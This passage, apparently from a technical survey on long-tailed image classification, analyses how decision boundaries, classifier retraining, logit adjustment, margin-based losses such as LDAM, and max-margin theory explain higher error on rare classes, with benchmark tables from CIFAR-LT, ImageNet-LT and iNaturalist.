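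Two variants change even less. τ-normalisation divides each weight vector by its length raised to a power τ (unrelated to the τ in logit adjustment), which keeps the vector's direction and needs no further training. Learnable weight scaling also keeps the directions, but learns one scale factor per class.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, list the original ImageNet-LT results for classifier retraining (cRT) as 49.6% overall and 27.3% on the Few classes. Cross-entropy on the same type of network, a ResNeXt-50, scores about 44.5% overall and 7.7% on Few. So features learned from imbalanced data, without any rebalancing, contained enough information to recognise over a quarter of the Few test images, but the original final layer recognised less than a third as many as the retrained one.

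Terven and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 and also combined the two corrections. They trained a network with Balanced Softmax, froze its features, and retrained the final layer with the same loss on batches of eight images from each of 16 random classes. They averaged their ImageNet-LT accuracies over three runs.

| Method | Many | Medium | Few | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
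| Cross-entropy | 68.8% | 47.0% | 22.4% | 46.0% |
| cRT | 65.2% | 50.5% | 32.5% | 49.4% |
| Balanced Softmax | 63.6% | 51.4% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| Balanced Softmax, final layer retrained | 54.5% | 48.5% | 45.1% | 49.4% |

Retraining the final layer after cross-entropy training raises accuracy on Few by 10 points and lowers it on Many by less than 4, which shrinks the gap between them from 46 points to 33. Balanced Softmax shrinks the gap further, to 25 points, but it also trains the features, so the final layer may not account for all of the reduction.

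Terven and colleagues' cross-entropy baseline is almost 15 points better on Few than the earlier one. They used a different network, a different kind of final layer and 200 epochs of training, any of which could have contributed. The improvement from cRT is smaller than in the original results, perhaps because there was less left to correct.

Even a retrained final layer can keep some bias towards common classes. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates this bias by averaging the probabilities the network gives each class, then divides it out. On networks whose final layer was retrained with cRT, this raises overall accuracy by 0.5 points on ImageNet-LT and 1.3 points on iNaturalist. These small gains suggest that little of this kind of bias remains after retraining.

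### The lengths of the weight vectors

τ-normalisation came from the observation that common classes tend to have longer weight vectors in the final layer. Leaving the offset aside, a logit is the length of the weight vector times the length of the feature times the cosine of the angle between them. A longer weight vector therefore gives its class a higher logit for any feature that points roughly its way, which moves the boundary towards the rarer class.

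The lengths of the weight vectors depend on the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. When Menon and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, larger classes had longer weight vectors. When they used Adam, length was either unrelated to class size or fell slightly as classes got larger. The average test error was about the same with both optimisers, so unequal lengths can't be necessary for the gap.

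Terven and colleagues' networks support the same conclusion. Their final layer has no offsets and rescales every weight vector and feature vector to length one, so each logit depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Cross-entropy training still left a gap between Many and Few of 46 points on ImageNet-LT and 56 points on CIFAR-100-LT. Because the weight vectors have equal lengths, any bias in the final layer must be in their directions.

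Rescaling can also increase error. On iNaturalist, dividing each weight vector by its full length raised the error from 38.7% to 48.1%, while the best partial rescaling lowered it to 34.1%. Menon and colleagues explain why adding an offset to the logits is safer. If a rare class has a negative logit and another class has a positive one, no rescaling by positive factors can rank the rare class first, but a large enough offset always can. Weight lengths are better seen as one symptom of a misplaced boundary under one common way of training than as its cause.

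### Giving the final layer plenty of balanced data

Retraining the final layer on the original images may still produce a poor boundary, even if the features are good. A rare class in CIFAR-100-LT may have five images, and showing them more often gives the network no information about where the rest of the class lies. Training the final layer on many new images of every class tests the features better. Experimenters have these extra images, although they are rarely available in real applications.

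Cao and colleagues ran such a test on CIFAR-10 with the step profile at R = 100. They trained three networks on the imbalanced data, one with plain cross-entropy, one with more weight on images of rare classes, and one with those images sampled more often. They froze each network's features before the learning rate dropped, trained a linear classifier on those features using part of the balanced validation set, and measured its error for each class on the rest. The classifiers showed little overfitting, so the errors mostly reflect the features and the difficulty of the classes.

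The features from plain cross-entropy were the best of the three, even though that network's own test error at that stage was similar or slightly worse. Rebalancing from the start had improved the boundary a little but made the features worse. This is a good reason to learn the features first and correct the boundary afterwards, as cRT does. Cao and colleagues applied the same logic in deferred reweighting, which trains normally until the learning rate drops and then gives rare classes more weight. Reweighting has little effect on a network that has already reached zero training error, but here it acts on the final stage of training. On the same data, deferred reweighting lowered the average error from 36.7% to 28.4%. Cao and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to the boundary because the network's weights move little in the second stage.

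Retraining the classifier on fresh, balanced data gives a lower limit on the share of the error that comes from the features, because the new classifier can compensate for some of their faults. For example, if a rare class's test features are all displaced in one direction, the classifier can learn that displacement from the fresh images. Retraining on the original images can't correct for this, and gives a lower limit on the share that comes from the boundary. The true division is between these two estimates, which may be far apart when a class has only a few images. Cao and colleagues tested features from the middle of training, and these may change by the end.

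More recent work applies similar tests to features from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of three contrastive methods designed for long-tailed data. Accuracy was 52.7, 45.1 and 43.5 points higher on the Many classes than on the Few classes. The paper attributes these differences to a bias in the features towards common classes, and reports similar accuracy across the groups for its own method. That explanation is sound if the linear classifiers were trained on balanced data, but if they were trained on the long-tailed training set, a misplaced boundary would also account for some of the difference.

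### The same test on newer networks

Most of this evidence comes from ResNets and their relatives, trained from random starting weights. Within that family, network size seems to make little difference to how much a better boundary helps. Menon and colleagues repeated their experiments with a ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as a ResNet-50. Adjusting the logits after training reduced its error by 4.2 points on ImageNet-LT and 4.8 on iNaturalist, compared with 3.6 and 4.9 for the ResNet-50.

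Foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, could behave differently, since most of what their features represent comes from pretraining. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) tested this by taking the features from a foundation model fine-tuned with plain cross-entropy and the final layer from training with logit adjustment. The combined network was about as accurate as one trained entirely with logit adjustment. The paper concludes that logit adjustment helps mainly by making the final layer more balanced and does little to improve the features of rare classes. This agrees with the results for older networks and suggests that pretraining alone does not put the boundary in the right place.

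Even methods that directly target the features also correct the decision boundary. The method in *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* enforces larger margins for rare classes and, on most benchmarks, fixes the directions of the final layer's weight vectors in advance, but it still applies logit adjustment after training.

### How much error a better boundary removes

Three of the experiments used a ResNet-32 on the CIFAR benchmarks at R = 100, so their results are comparable. The excess error is the error of plain cross-entropy on the long-tailed data minus the error that Cui and colleagues measured with the full balanced dataset (6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on CIFAR-100). The table shows how much of that excess each correction removed.

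| Correction | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred reweighting (Cao and colleagues) | 4.5 of 23.0 points (20%) | 2.3 of 32.6 points (7%) |
| Logit adjustment after training, best τ (Menon and colleagues) | 8.1 of 20.6 points (39%) | 3.7 of 32.5 points (11%) |
| Balanced Softmax, final layer retrained (Terven and colleagues) | 6.6 of 22.2 points (30%) | 3.7 of 33.6 points (11%) |

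By this rough estimate, a misplaced boundary accounts for roughly a fifth to two fifths of the excess error on CIFAR-10-LT and about a tenth on CIFAR-100-LT. Only the correction in the middle row changes nothing but the offsets. The other two also change the features somewhat, though the results in all three rows are fairly similar.

A misplaced boundary probably accounts for a smaller share of the gap on CIFAR-100-LT because its rarest classes have five images rather than 50. With so few images, neither the features nor the boundary's position can be very accurate. Imbalance doesn't explain all of the remaining gap either, since the long-tailed datasets also have far fewer images in total.

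These are shares of the average error, and the answer is different for the gap between classes. On ImageNet-LT, cRT closed 14 of the 46 points between Many and Few in Terven and colleagues' experiments, or about 30%. A correction that favours the rare classes more strongly can close more of the gap, or even reverse it. On Places-LT, their combined method reached 28.4% on Few and only 26.2% on Many, so by that measure the whole gap was a matter of the boundary. Yet the overall accuracy was also just 28.4%, less than one point better than before the final layer was retrained. (All their accuracies on Places-LT are low. They obtained 25.9% overall with cRT, for which the original result was 36.7%.)

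Moving the boundary to correct for imbalance raises accuracy on rare classes but lowers it on common ones, and the further it moves, the smaller the gain and the larger the loss. In the two-Gaussian example, moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0 reduces the minority's error by 6.5 points and increases the majority's by 2.8. Moving it another 0.50, to −0.50, reduces the minority's error by only 2.8 points and increases the majority's by 6.5. The two classes have then swapped their original error rates, so the average error is back to 5.9%.

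Something similar may have happened on ImageNet-LT. Retraining the final layer after Balanced Softmax raised accuracy by 6.9 points on Few but lowered it by 9.1 on Many and 2.9 on Medium, and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Drawing classes equally often already removes the effect of class frequency on the final layer, and Balanced Softmax then corrects for it again. In the two-Gaussian example, this double correction would put the threshold at −0.50. Menon and colleagues show for two classes that combining a full reweighting with a full adjustment no longer minimises the average error. In practice, the second correction can still help when the first was too weak, and overall accuracy rose slightly on both CIFAR benchmarks and on Places-LT.

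Closing the gap between classes is therefore a poor test of whether a network has learned the rare classes well. A more informative test is the network's average accuracy with the best decision boundary its features allow. On CIFAR-100-LT, final accuracy was between 40% and 42% in all three experiments, compared with 71% after training on the full balanced dataset.

Logit adjustment corrects for how often each class appears, but it also assumes that a class's training images are distributed like its test images. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this assumption fails for rare classes, whose few training images represent them poorly and whose test images remain widely spread in feature space. An offset that depends only on $n_c$ can't correct for this, because two classes with five images each receive the same offset, however well those images represent them.

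## What do margins predict about rare-class error?

Many different decision boundaries can fit every training image, and a network's errors on new images depend on which one training produces. Margin theory describes where the boundary tends to go, and it implies that rare classes should have wider margins than common ones.

### The boundary that training approaches

Suppose that the features stay fixed and that a flat boundary can separate the classes. Cross-entropy then has no minimum at any finite weights. Once every training example is on the right side, doubling the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, keeps lengthening them. Predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved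 that this direction converges. For two classes with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and a single weight vector $w$, after $t$ steps

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \ln t + r(t)$$

The remainder $r(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set, and $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector for which $y_i\,\hat{w} \cdot h(x_i) \geq 1$ on every training example. This vector defines the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest training examples.

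An example with margin $m$ contributes to each training step roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$, so an example with a margin of 10 contributes about 7 times as much as one with a margin of 12. When the weights have doubled, the margins are 20 and 24, and the first example contributes about 55 times as much as the second. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary have much influence.

The condition on $\hat{w}$ does not include class sizes. Every example must meet the same threshold, whether its class has 5,000 examples or 50, and adding copies of an example does not change $\hat{w}$. Size still matters indirectly, because a larger class is more likely to contain an unusual example that lies close to the other class.

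Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy with many classes, but it holds only under certain conditions. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that gradient descent may not converge to the max-margin direction if the loss falls too slowly as margins grow. In a test by Soudry and colleagues, the Adam optimiser also reached a different boundary. The proof also assumes fixed features, whereas a deep network's features change during training.

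Convergence is also very slow. Late in training, the weights mostly get longer and turn only gradually (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The distance to the final direction shrinks like $1/\ln t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the full CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, but the length of its final-layer weights only doubled. Its error on new images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, and most of that drop came by epoch 400.

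### Why heavier weights on rare examples fade

Reweighting, an obvious remedy for imbalance, multiplies the loss on rare examples by a factor $\omega$. It cannot change the max-margin classifier, because that classifier depends only on where the examples lie.

A small example shows how the effect disappears. Put one rare example at $x = 1$ and one common example at $x = -1$, with the score $wx + b$ and the loss $e^{-m}$. The total loss is $\omega e^{-(w+b)} + e^{-(w-b)}$, and for any given $w$ the best offset is $b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\omega$. The boundary is therefore at

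$$x = -\frac{\ln \omega}{2w}$$

With $\omega = 100$, the boundary is at −0.46 when $w = 5$, well towards the common example, but at −0.046 when $w = 50$. In this example $w$ grows like $\ln t$, so increasing it from 5 to 50 would take more than $10^{19}$ times as many steps. The effect fades in theory, but training may not run long enough for the change to be noticeable.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that it can fade within an ordinary experiment. They trained a small convolutional network to tell CIFAR-10's cats from its dogs, with 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation. Networks with different weights then agreed on 82% of test labels on average, while networks that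 differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. (The first figure comes from majority votes over nine runs for each weighting, which probably raises it a little.)

They also deleted some of the images of one class. The network then labelled more test images as the larger class, and weighting the losses to compensate did not correct this.

These networks were small and mostly trained at a constant learning rate without regularisation. Changes to the training restored some of reweighting's effect. One was L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared length of the weights. This fits the small example, where the boundary stays off-centre if $w$ can't grow. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the weights and did not restore the effect. Reweighting still had an effect after 1,000 epochs in a ResNet with batch normalisation, which rescales the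 values passed between layers, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

Stopping early also preserves the effect of the weights. The language model BERT usually needs only three or four epochs of fine-tuning, but its predictions under extreme weights took over 100 to settle. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later used the max-margin direction to explain formally why this effect fades.

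Networks on long-tailed benchmarks usually train for 90 to 200 epochs with an L2 penalty, so reweighting does affect them, though it sometimes raises the error. Cao and colleagues tested weights based on Cui and colleagues' formula at $R = 100$. On CIFAR-10, the weights lowered the error from 29.6% to 27.6% under the exponential profile. On CIFAR-100, they raised it from 61.7% to 66.0% under the exponential profile and from 61.5% to 78.7% under the step profile. Large weights can make optimisation unstable, and Cao and colleagues found that a reweighted network underfitted in their most imbalanced setting.

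According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the benefit of weighting in a finite training run depends partly on how it affects the margin. Cao and colleagues proposed setting the margins directly.

### A bound on the error of each class

Their starting point is an upper bound on the test error of each class. If the network fits all its training examples, then with high probability over the choice of training set,

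$$E_c \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma_c}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{n_c}} + \frac{\ln n}{\sqrt{n_c}}$$

The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". $C(\mathcal{F})$ measures the complexity of the family of functions the network could compute, roughly its capacity to fit arbitrary labels. It is the same for every class. The main term shrinks as the class gets more examples or a wider margin. The second term, which Cao and colleagues treat as minor, does not depend on the margin.

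The proof applies a standard margin bound to each class separately. It can do this because the bound holds for any set of independent examples from one distribution, and the $n_c$ training examples of class $c$ are such a set. The usual version of the bound pools the classes and contains only the total number of examples and the smallest margin of any class.

If all margins are equal, the main term is ten times larger for a class with 50 examples than for one with 5,000. Wider margins for the rare class would reduce its term, but at the expense of the common class. With two classes, changing the offset moves the boundary, which adds to one margin exactly what it takes from the other. The total $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = \beta$ therefore stays fixed, and the best division minimises

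$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}$$

Substituting $\gamma_2 = \beta - \gamma_1$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1^2\sqrt{n_1}} = \frac{1}{\gamma_2^2\sqrt{n_2}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma_c \propto n_c^{-1/4}$$

For classes of 5,000 and 50 examples, the minority's margin should be $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times the majority's. The table compares three ways of dividing a total margin of 2 between them and omits $C(\mathcal{F})$ and the second term of the bound.

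| Margin rule | Majority margin | Minority margin | Majority term | Minority term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.141 | 0.156 |
| $n_c^{-1/4}$ | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.029 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| $n_c^{-1/2}$ | 0.18 | 1.82 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.156 |

The best division lowers the sum by about a fifth, and the minority's term is still 3.2 times the majority's. The rule in the last row makes the two terms equal, which minimises the larger of them, but their sum is no lower than with equal margins. Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) derived this rule for the error of the worst class in *Importance Tempering*. The exponent in the best division also depends on the type of bound. Cao and colleagues note that a bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/n_c$ would give $n_c^{-1/3}$ instead.

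### The label-distribution-aware margin loss

Cao and colleagues turned the rule into a training loss, the label-distribution-aware margin (LDAM) loss. It subtracts $\Delta_y$ from the true class's logit before computing cross-entropy:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y - \Delta_y}}{e^{z_y - \Delta_y} + \sum_{c \neq y} e^{z_c}}, \qquad \Delta_c = \frac{k}{n_c^{1/4}}$$

For an image to have the same loss as before, its score for the correct class must exceed its scores for the other classes by an extra $\Delta_y$, which is larger for rarer classes. The derivation covers only two classes, so using the rule for ten or a hundred is an extrapolation.

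Cao and colleagues fix the lengths of the features and weight vectors at one and choose the constant $k$ so that the largest $\Delta_c$ is 0.5 on CIFAR. With $R = 100$, the largest class then has a $\Delta_c$ of 0.16. They combine the loss with deferred reweighting, which starts at epoch 160 of 200 on CIFAR. The table shows the average test error of a ResNet-32 at $R = 100$.

| Training | CIFAR-10, exponential | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, exponential | CIFAR-100, step |
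|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.6% | 36.7% | 61.7% | 61.5% |
| LDAM loss | 26.7% | 33.4% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Deferred reweighting | 25.1% | 28.4% | 59.3% | 58.9% |
| Deferred reweighting, same margin for all classes | 24.9% | 27.7% | 59.5% | 58.9% |
| Deferred reweighting, LDAM loss | 23.0% | 23.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows. Adding the same margin for every class to deferred reweighting barely changes the error, while giving rarer classes wider margins lowers it by a further 1.5 to 4.6 points. The margins therefore seem to help because they depend on class size. The experiment doesn't test the exponent, so another rule that favours rare classes might have worked as well.

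On iNaturalist 2018, the LDAM loss lowered the error from 42.9% to 35.4%, deferred reweighting lowered it to 36.3%, and the two together lowered it to 32.0%. On IMDB film reviews, using both methods lowered the error on the rare negative reviews from 70.8% to 30.8% but raised the error on positive reviews from 2.9% to 4.9%. Plain reweighting lowered the error on negative reviews only to 42.1% and raised the error on positive reviews to 5.2%.

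Later results are less favourable. *A Unified Generalization Analysis of Re-Weighting and Logit-Adjustment for Imbalanced Learning* (2023) repeated the CIFAR experiments with five random seeds. At $R = 10$ on CIFAR-100, the LDAM loss by itself was 1 point worse than cross-entropy under the exponential profile and 4 points worse under the step profile. At $R = 100$ it still improved on deferred reweighting in three of the four settings, but the earlier 4-point improvement on CIFAR-100 with the step profile disappeared.

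### Additive and multiplicative adjustment

The LDAM loss and the logit-adjusted loss both shift logits by a fixed amount, whose effect fades as the logits grow, just as the effect of an example weight does. When an example has a large margin $m$, weighting it by $\omega$ is almost equivalent to subtracting $\ln\omega$ from the margin, because $\omega e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln\omega)}$. A weight of 100, for example, is like subtracting 4.6. Rescaling the features and classifier weights prevents this fading in the LDAM loss by keeping the logits from growing.

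Multiplying the margin by a factor avoids the problem in another way. With two classes, suppose the loss on an example of class $c$ is $\log(1 + e^{-a_c m})$. Late in training, the closest examples of the two classes have a similar influence only if $a_1\gamma_1 \approx a_2\gamma_2$, so the margins approach the ratio

$$\frac{\gamma_{\min}}{\gamma_{\text{maj}}} = \frac{a_{\text{maj}}}{a_{\min}}$$

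If the loss multiplies a rare class's logits by a third of the common class's factor, the rare class ends up with three times the common class's margin, however large the logits become. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers on any separable data in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021). They also proved that class weights on the loss and additive offsets to the logits have no effect in the limit. Lu and colleagues extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the network's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a power of that number. For these networks, the theorem guarantees only that the limit satisfies the necessary conditions for an optimum, which other solutions can also satisfy.

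The factor has a drawback at the start of training, when all scores are near zero. An example's influence is then proportional to $a_c$, so the factor acts as a weight, and this weight is smaller for the rare class. Kini and colleagues therefore combined the two adjustments in their vector-scaling loss, where the additive part helps early in training and the multiplicative part helps late. The table gives the average test error they measured for each version on the CIFAR benchmarks at $R = 100$.

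| Loss | CIFAR-10, exponential | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, exponential | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 28.1% | 37.3% | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Additive (logit adjustment) | 19.2% | 21.8% | 57.1% | 54.3% |
| Multiplicative | 20.5% | 26.7% | 57.4% | 55.9% |
| Both | 19.2% | 20.9% | 56.5% | 53.5% |

Additive adjustment, which should have no effect in the limit, did better than multiplicative adjustment in all four settings. Combining the two improved on additive adjustment alone by less than a point. The most likely reason is that the networks were far from the limit. With one choice of factors on CIFAR-10, the network trained with multiplicative adjustment had fitted only about 93% of its training images after 200 epochs. Kini and colleagues chose the hyperparameters of all three adjusted losses on the test images, which somewhat overstates their performance relative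 to cross-entropy. The combined loss had an extra advantage because it had two hyperparameters to tune.

With more than two classes, there are also two ways to apply the factors, which Mor and Carmon distinguish. The first scales the whole margin by the true class's factor. Only this method sets the margins, and it guarantees that the trained classifier fits separable data. The second, class-dependent temperature, scales each logit by its own class's factor. It can leave training errors when there are three or more classes, and has no effect in the limit when there are two classes with separate weight vectors.

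Lu and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 with the step profile and $R = 100$. Scaling whole margins, which directly controls the training margins, raised the accuracy of the worst class from 21.5% to 25.9%, while scaling each logit by its own class's factor raised it to 57.2%. They attribute the difference to how each version arranges the classes in the last layer. Whatever the reason, the benefit of multiplicative factors can't come only from wider margins on the training examples.

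They also varied the exponent that sets how steeply the factors depend on class size. On CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, an exponent of about 1/2 gave the best accuracy on the worst class, as their rule predicts. It also gave the best average accuracy, although Cao and colleagues' argument implies that 1/4 should be best for that.

### How much the bound explains

Different upper bounds do not prove that the errors differ, since the minority's bound can be ten times the majority's while both classes have the same error, as long as that error is below both bounds. For a class with 50 examples, the bound is also too loose to rule out any error rate. In a training set of 5,050, even the supposedly minor term $\ln n/\sqrt{n_c}$ is about 1.2 before counting the hidden constant, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is more useful for suggesting a loss function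 than for predicting the size of the gap.

Its advice also depends on which error matters. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Scales*, derived a margin bound for ordinary error, where test classes have the same frequencies as training classes. For two classes whose features have similar lengths, the main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1}{\gamma_1^2} + \frac{n_2}{\gamma_2^2}}$$

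Minimising this with a fixed total margin gives $\gamma_c \propto n_c^{1/3}$, so the majority class should have the wider margin. With 5,000 and 50 examples and a total margin of 2, the majority class gets 1.65 and the minority class 0.35, almost the reverse of Cao and colleagues' division. The two analyses address different problems, although Cortes and colleagues describe them as contradictory. Giving the majority class the wider margin is sensible if 99% of test examples come from that class.

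Cortes and colleagues used test sets with the same imbalance as the training sets. On CIFAR-10 with the exponential profile and $R = 100$, a ResNet-34 scored 95.7% with cross-entropy, 95.9% with the LDAM loss and 96.6% with their own method. The LDAM loss did not lower the score, although it gives rarer classes larger margins and the $n_c^{1/3}$ rule for this measure gives them smaller ones. The experiments do not test that rule, because Cortes and colleagues chose their margins by cross-validation.

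Cao and colleagues' bound also fails to explain why deferring the reweighting helps so much. *A Unified Generalization Analysis* traces this to a step in the proof that limits how fast the loss can change by a single constant for all classes, which hides the differences between losses. It uses a separate constant for each class instead. For a reweighted cross-entropy loss, class $c$ then adds a term proportional to

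$$\omega_c\sqrt{n_c/n}\,(1 - p_c)$$

where $\omega_c$ is the weight of the class, and $p_c$ is close to 1 if the network gives a high score to even its least certain training example of that class. Reweighting from the start slows learning on the common classes and keeps their $p_c$ low. Deferring it lets the network fit the common classes first and the rare ones afterwards. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR, deferred reweighting did produce more even training accuracy across the classes, along with higher test accuracy.

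This is still an upper bound, and it is loose. It divides the other terms by the number of classes times the smallest class's share of the data, which makes them about 25 times larger on CIFAR-10 at $R = 100$.

Neither version accounts for how the data are distributed. Cao and colleagues' bound is the same for two classes with the same number of examples and the same training margin, even if one is a tight cluster far from everything else and the other overlaps its neighbours. Class size alone can give the wrong order, as it did for two of the classes in Aizawa and colleagues' run. A wide margin on 50 training images helps only if new images of the class fall in roughly the same place, and predicting whether they will requires assumptions about the data.

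## Why does a classifier that fits every training example err more on the rare class?

Margin bounds hold for any distribution of the data, which is partly why they are too loose to predict an error rate. If we assume a specific distribution, we can often calculate each class's error. Lyu and colleagues did this for two Gaussian classes when the dimension of the features is comparable to the number of training examples. Mor and Carmon did it for any number of classes when the dimension is much larger than the number of examples. Both analyse the max-margin classifier, which a model approaches when trained for a long time on separable data. Both find that this classifier errs more on the rare class even though it fits every training example.

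### Two classes and thousands of useless features

In Lyu and colleagues' model, each example belongs to the minority ($y = +1$) with probability π and to the majority ($y = -1$) otherwise. Its feature $x$ has $d$ entries and follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance 1 in every direction. Rotating the axes doesn't change the problem, so suppose that $\mu$, which has length $m$, lies along the first axis. The first entry then has mean $m$ for the minority and $-m$ for the majority, and the other entries are noise.

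Their main simulation has $n$ = 10,000 training examples, $d$ = 4,000, $m$ = 1.75 and π = 0.15. Taken alone, the first entry is the one-dimensional example used earlier to illustrate logit adjustment, where a threshold at 0 misclassifies 4.0% of each class. The other 3,999 entries contain no information about the class.

An ideal classifier would give the useless entries no weight. The max-margin classifier is learned from the training data, and it gives them some weight because they help it fit examples that the first entry puts on the wrong side. In 4,000 dimensions, the noise in one example is nearly perpendicular to the noise in any other. Adding a small multiple of a training example to the weight vector therefore raises that example's score considerably but hardly affects the score of a new example. With enough of these additions, the classifier can fit all 10,000 examples.

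### Truncated training margins

With two classes, a single score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ is enough, and the classifier predicts the minority when the score is positive. The margin of an example is $y f(x)$. Fix the length of $w$ at 1, and let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\mu$, so that $a = 1$ would mean a perfect direction. For a new example, the margin is

$$am + b + G \;\;\text{(minority)}, \qquad am - b + G \;\;\text{(majority)}$$

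where $G$ is a standard normal variable. Lyu and colleagues proved that, as $n$ and $d$ grow in a fixed proportion, the margins of the training examples follow almost the same distribution:

$$\max(\gamma,\; am + b + G) \;\;\text{(minority)}, \qquad \max(\gamma,\; am - b + G) \;\;\text{(majority)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the classifier's margin. The training margins follow the same bell curve as the test margins, except that every value below $\gamma$ has moved up to exactly $\gamma$. The classifier therefore makes no errors on the training examples, but it misclassifies new examples whose margins fall below zero.

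For the simulation, their equations give $a$ = 0.72, $b$ = −0.60 and $\gamma$ = 0.94. New minority examples have an average margin of 0.67, and new majority examples 1.86. About 61% of the minority's training examples lie exactly on the margin, compared with 18% of the majority's. If $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, the test errors are

$$E_{\min} = Q(am + b) = 25\%, \qquad E_{\text{maj}} = Q(am - b) = 3\%$$

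The training error is zero for both classes, so the whole 22-point gap is a difference in class generalisation gaps.

This truncation occurs only when the data are separable, meaning that a flat boundary can fit every example. No such boundary exists when $n/d$ exceeds a critical value that depends on π and $m$. Above that value, logistic regression raises low training margins more gradually, and the effect fades as $n/d$ grows.

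### A shared limit on distortion

Call the amount by which training raises an example's margin its push, so an example that would have had a margin of −0.5 and ends up at 0.94 has a push of 1.44. The classifier can't push every example as far as it likes. Lyu and colleagues show that the average squared push over all training examples has a limit:

$$\pi\, \overline{P^2_{\min}} + (1-\pi)\, \overline{P^2_{\text{maj}}} = (1 - a^2)\,\frac{d}{n}$$

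The bars denote averages within each class. The limit is higher with more dimensions per example, because there is more room to fit each example separately. It also depends on $1 - a^2$, the share of the squared length of $w$ that is perpendicular to the informative direction, because that part does the pushing. In the simulation, the limit is about 0.19.

Pushing every minority example by 1 would add 0.15 to the left side, while pushing every majority example by 1 would add 0.85. The classifier therefore moves the boundary towards the minority to get the largest margin within the limit. The few minority examples then need a larger push, and the many majority examples need a smaller one.

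The boundary stops moving when a further small step would save as much on one class as it costs on the other. Setting the derivative of the left side with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$\pi\, \overline{P}_{\min} = (1-\pi)\, \overline{P}_{\text{maj}}$$

The average push is inversely proportional to class size. In the simulation it is 0.55 for the minority class and 0.10 for the majority, a ratio of 0.85 to 0.15. New examples get no push, so test error is higher for the minority class, whose training examples got the larger push.

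Lyu and colleagues varied π in smaller simulations with 100 examples in 200 dimensions. As π approached zero, the error on the minority class rose towards 100% and the error on the majority class fell towards zero.

### Images, reviews and cells

Lyu and colleagues also looked for truncation in real features. They trained a linear classifier on the fixed features of a pretrained network, using an imbalanced pair of classes.

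| Data | Minority class | Features | Training examples | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | Deer (against dogs) | 512 | 555 | 0.1 |
| IMDB film reviews | Negative reviews | 768 | 6,377 | 0.02 |
| Blood cells, by gene activity | Memory T cells (against naive T cells) | 2,000 | 953 | 0.2 |

The cell data needed no network, because the activity of the 2,000 genes served as the features. In all three cases, truncated bell curves fitted the training scores, and the truncation removed more of the minority's curve than of the majority's. In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Lyu and colleagues added a similar plot for the internal activations of Llama-3-8B, a language model, on true and false answers. They also found the pattern with three CIFAR-10 classes, although they have proved the theorem only for two classes.

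These checks support the shape of the distributions but do not test whether the equations predict the error rates, which would require knowing $m$ and the spread of each class in advance. The features also came from favourable conditions. The ResNet-18 for the CIFAR-10 test had trained on the full balanced training set, including 5,000 images of deer, before the linear classifier trained on about 55 other images of deer.

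### What moving the boundary leaves behind

The obvious correction is to require a wider margin for the minority, $\tau$ times the majority's. (This τ is a ratio of margins, unrelated to the multiplier in logit adjustment.) Lyu and colleagues proved that this changes only the offset:

$$w(\tau) = w(1), \qquad b(\tau) = b(1) + \frac{\tau - 1}{\tau + 1}\,\gamma(1)$$

For any direction $w$, the offset only determines how the distance along $w$ between the closest examples of the two classes is split between the two margins. The best direction is therefore the one that makes this distance greatest, whatever the value of $\tau$. So for two classes and fixed features, margin adjustment is the same as shifting the boundary after training.

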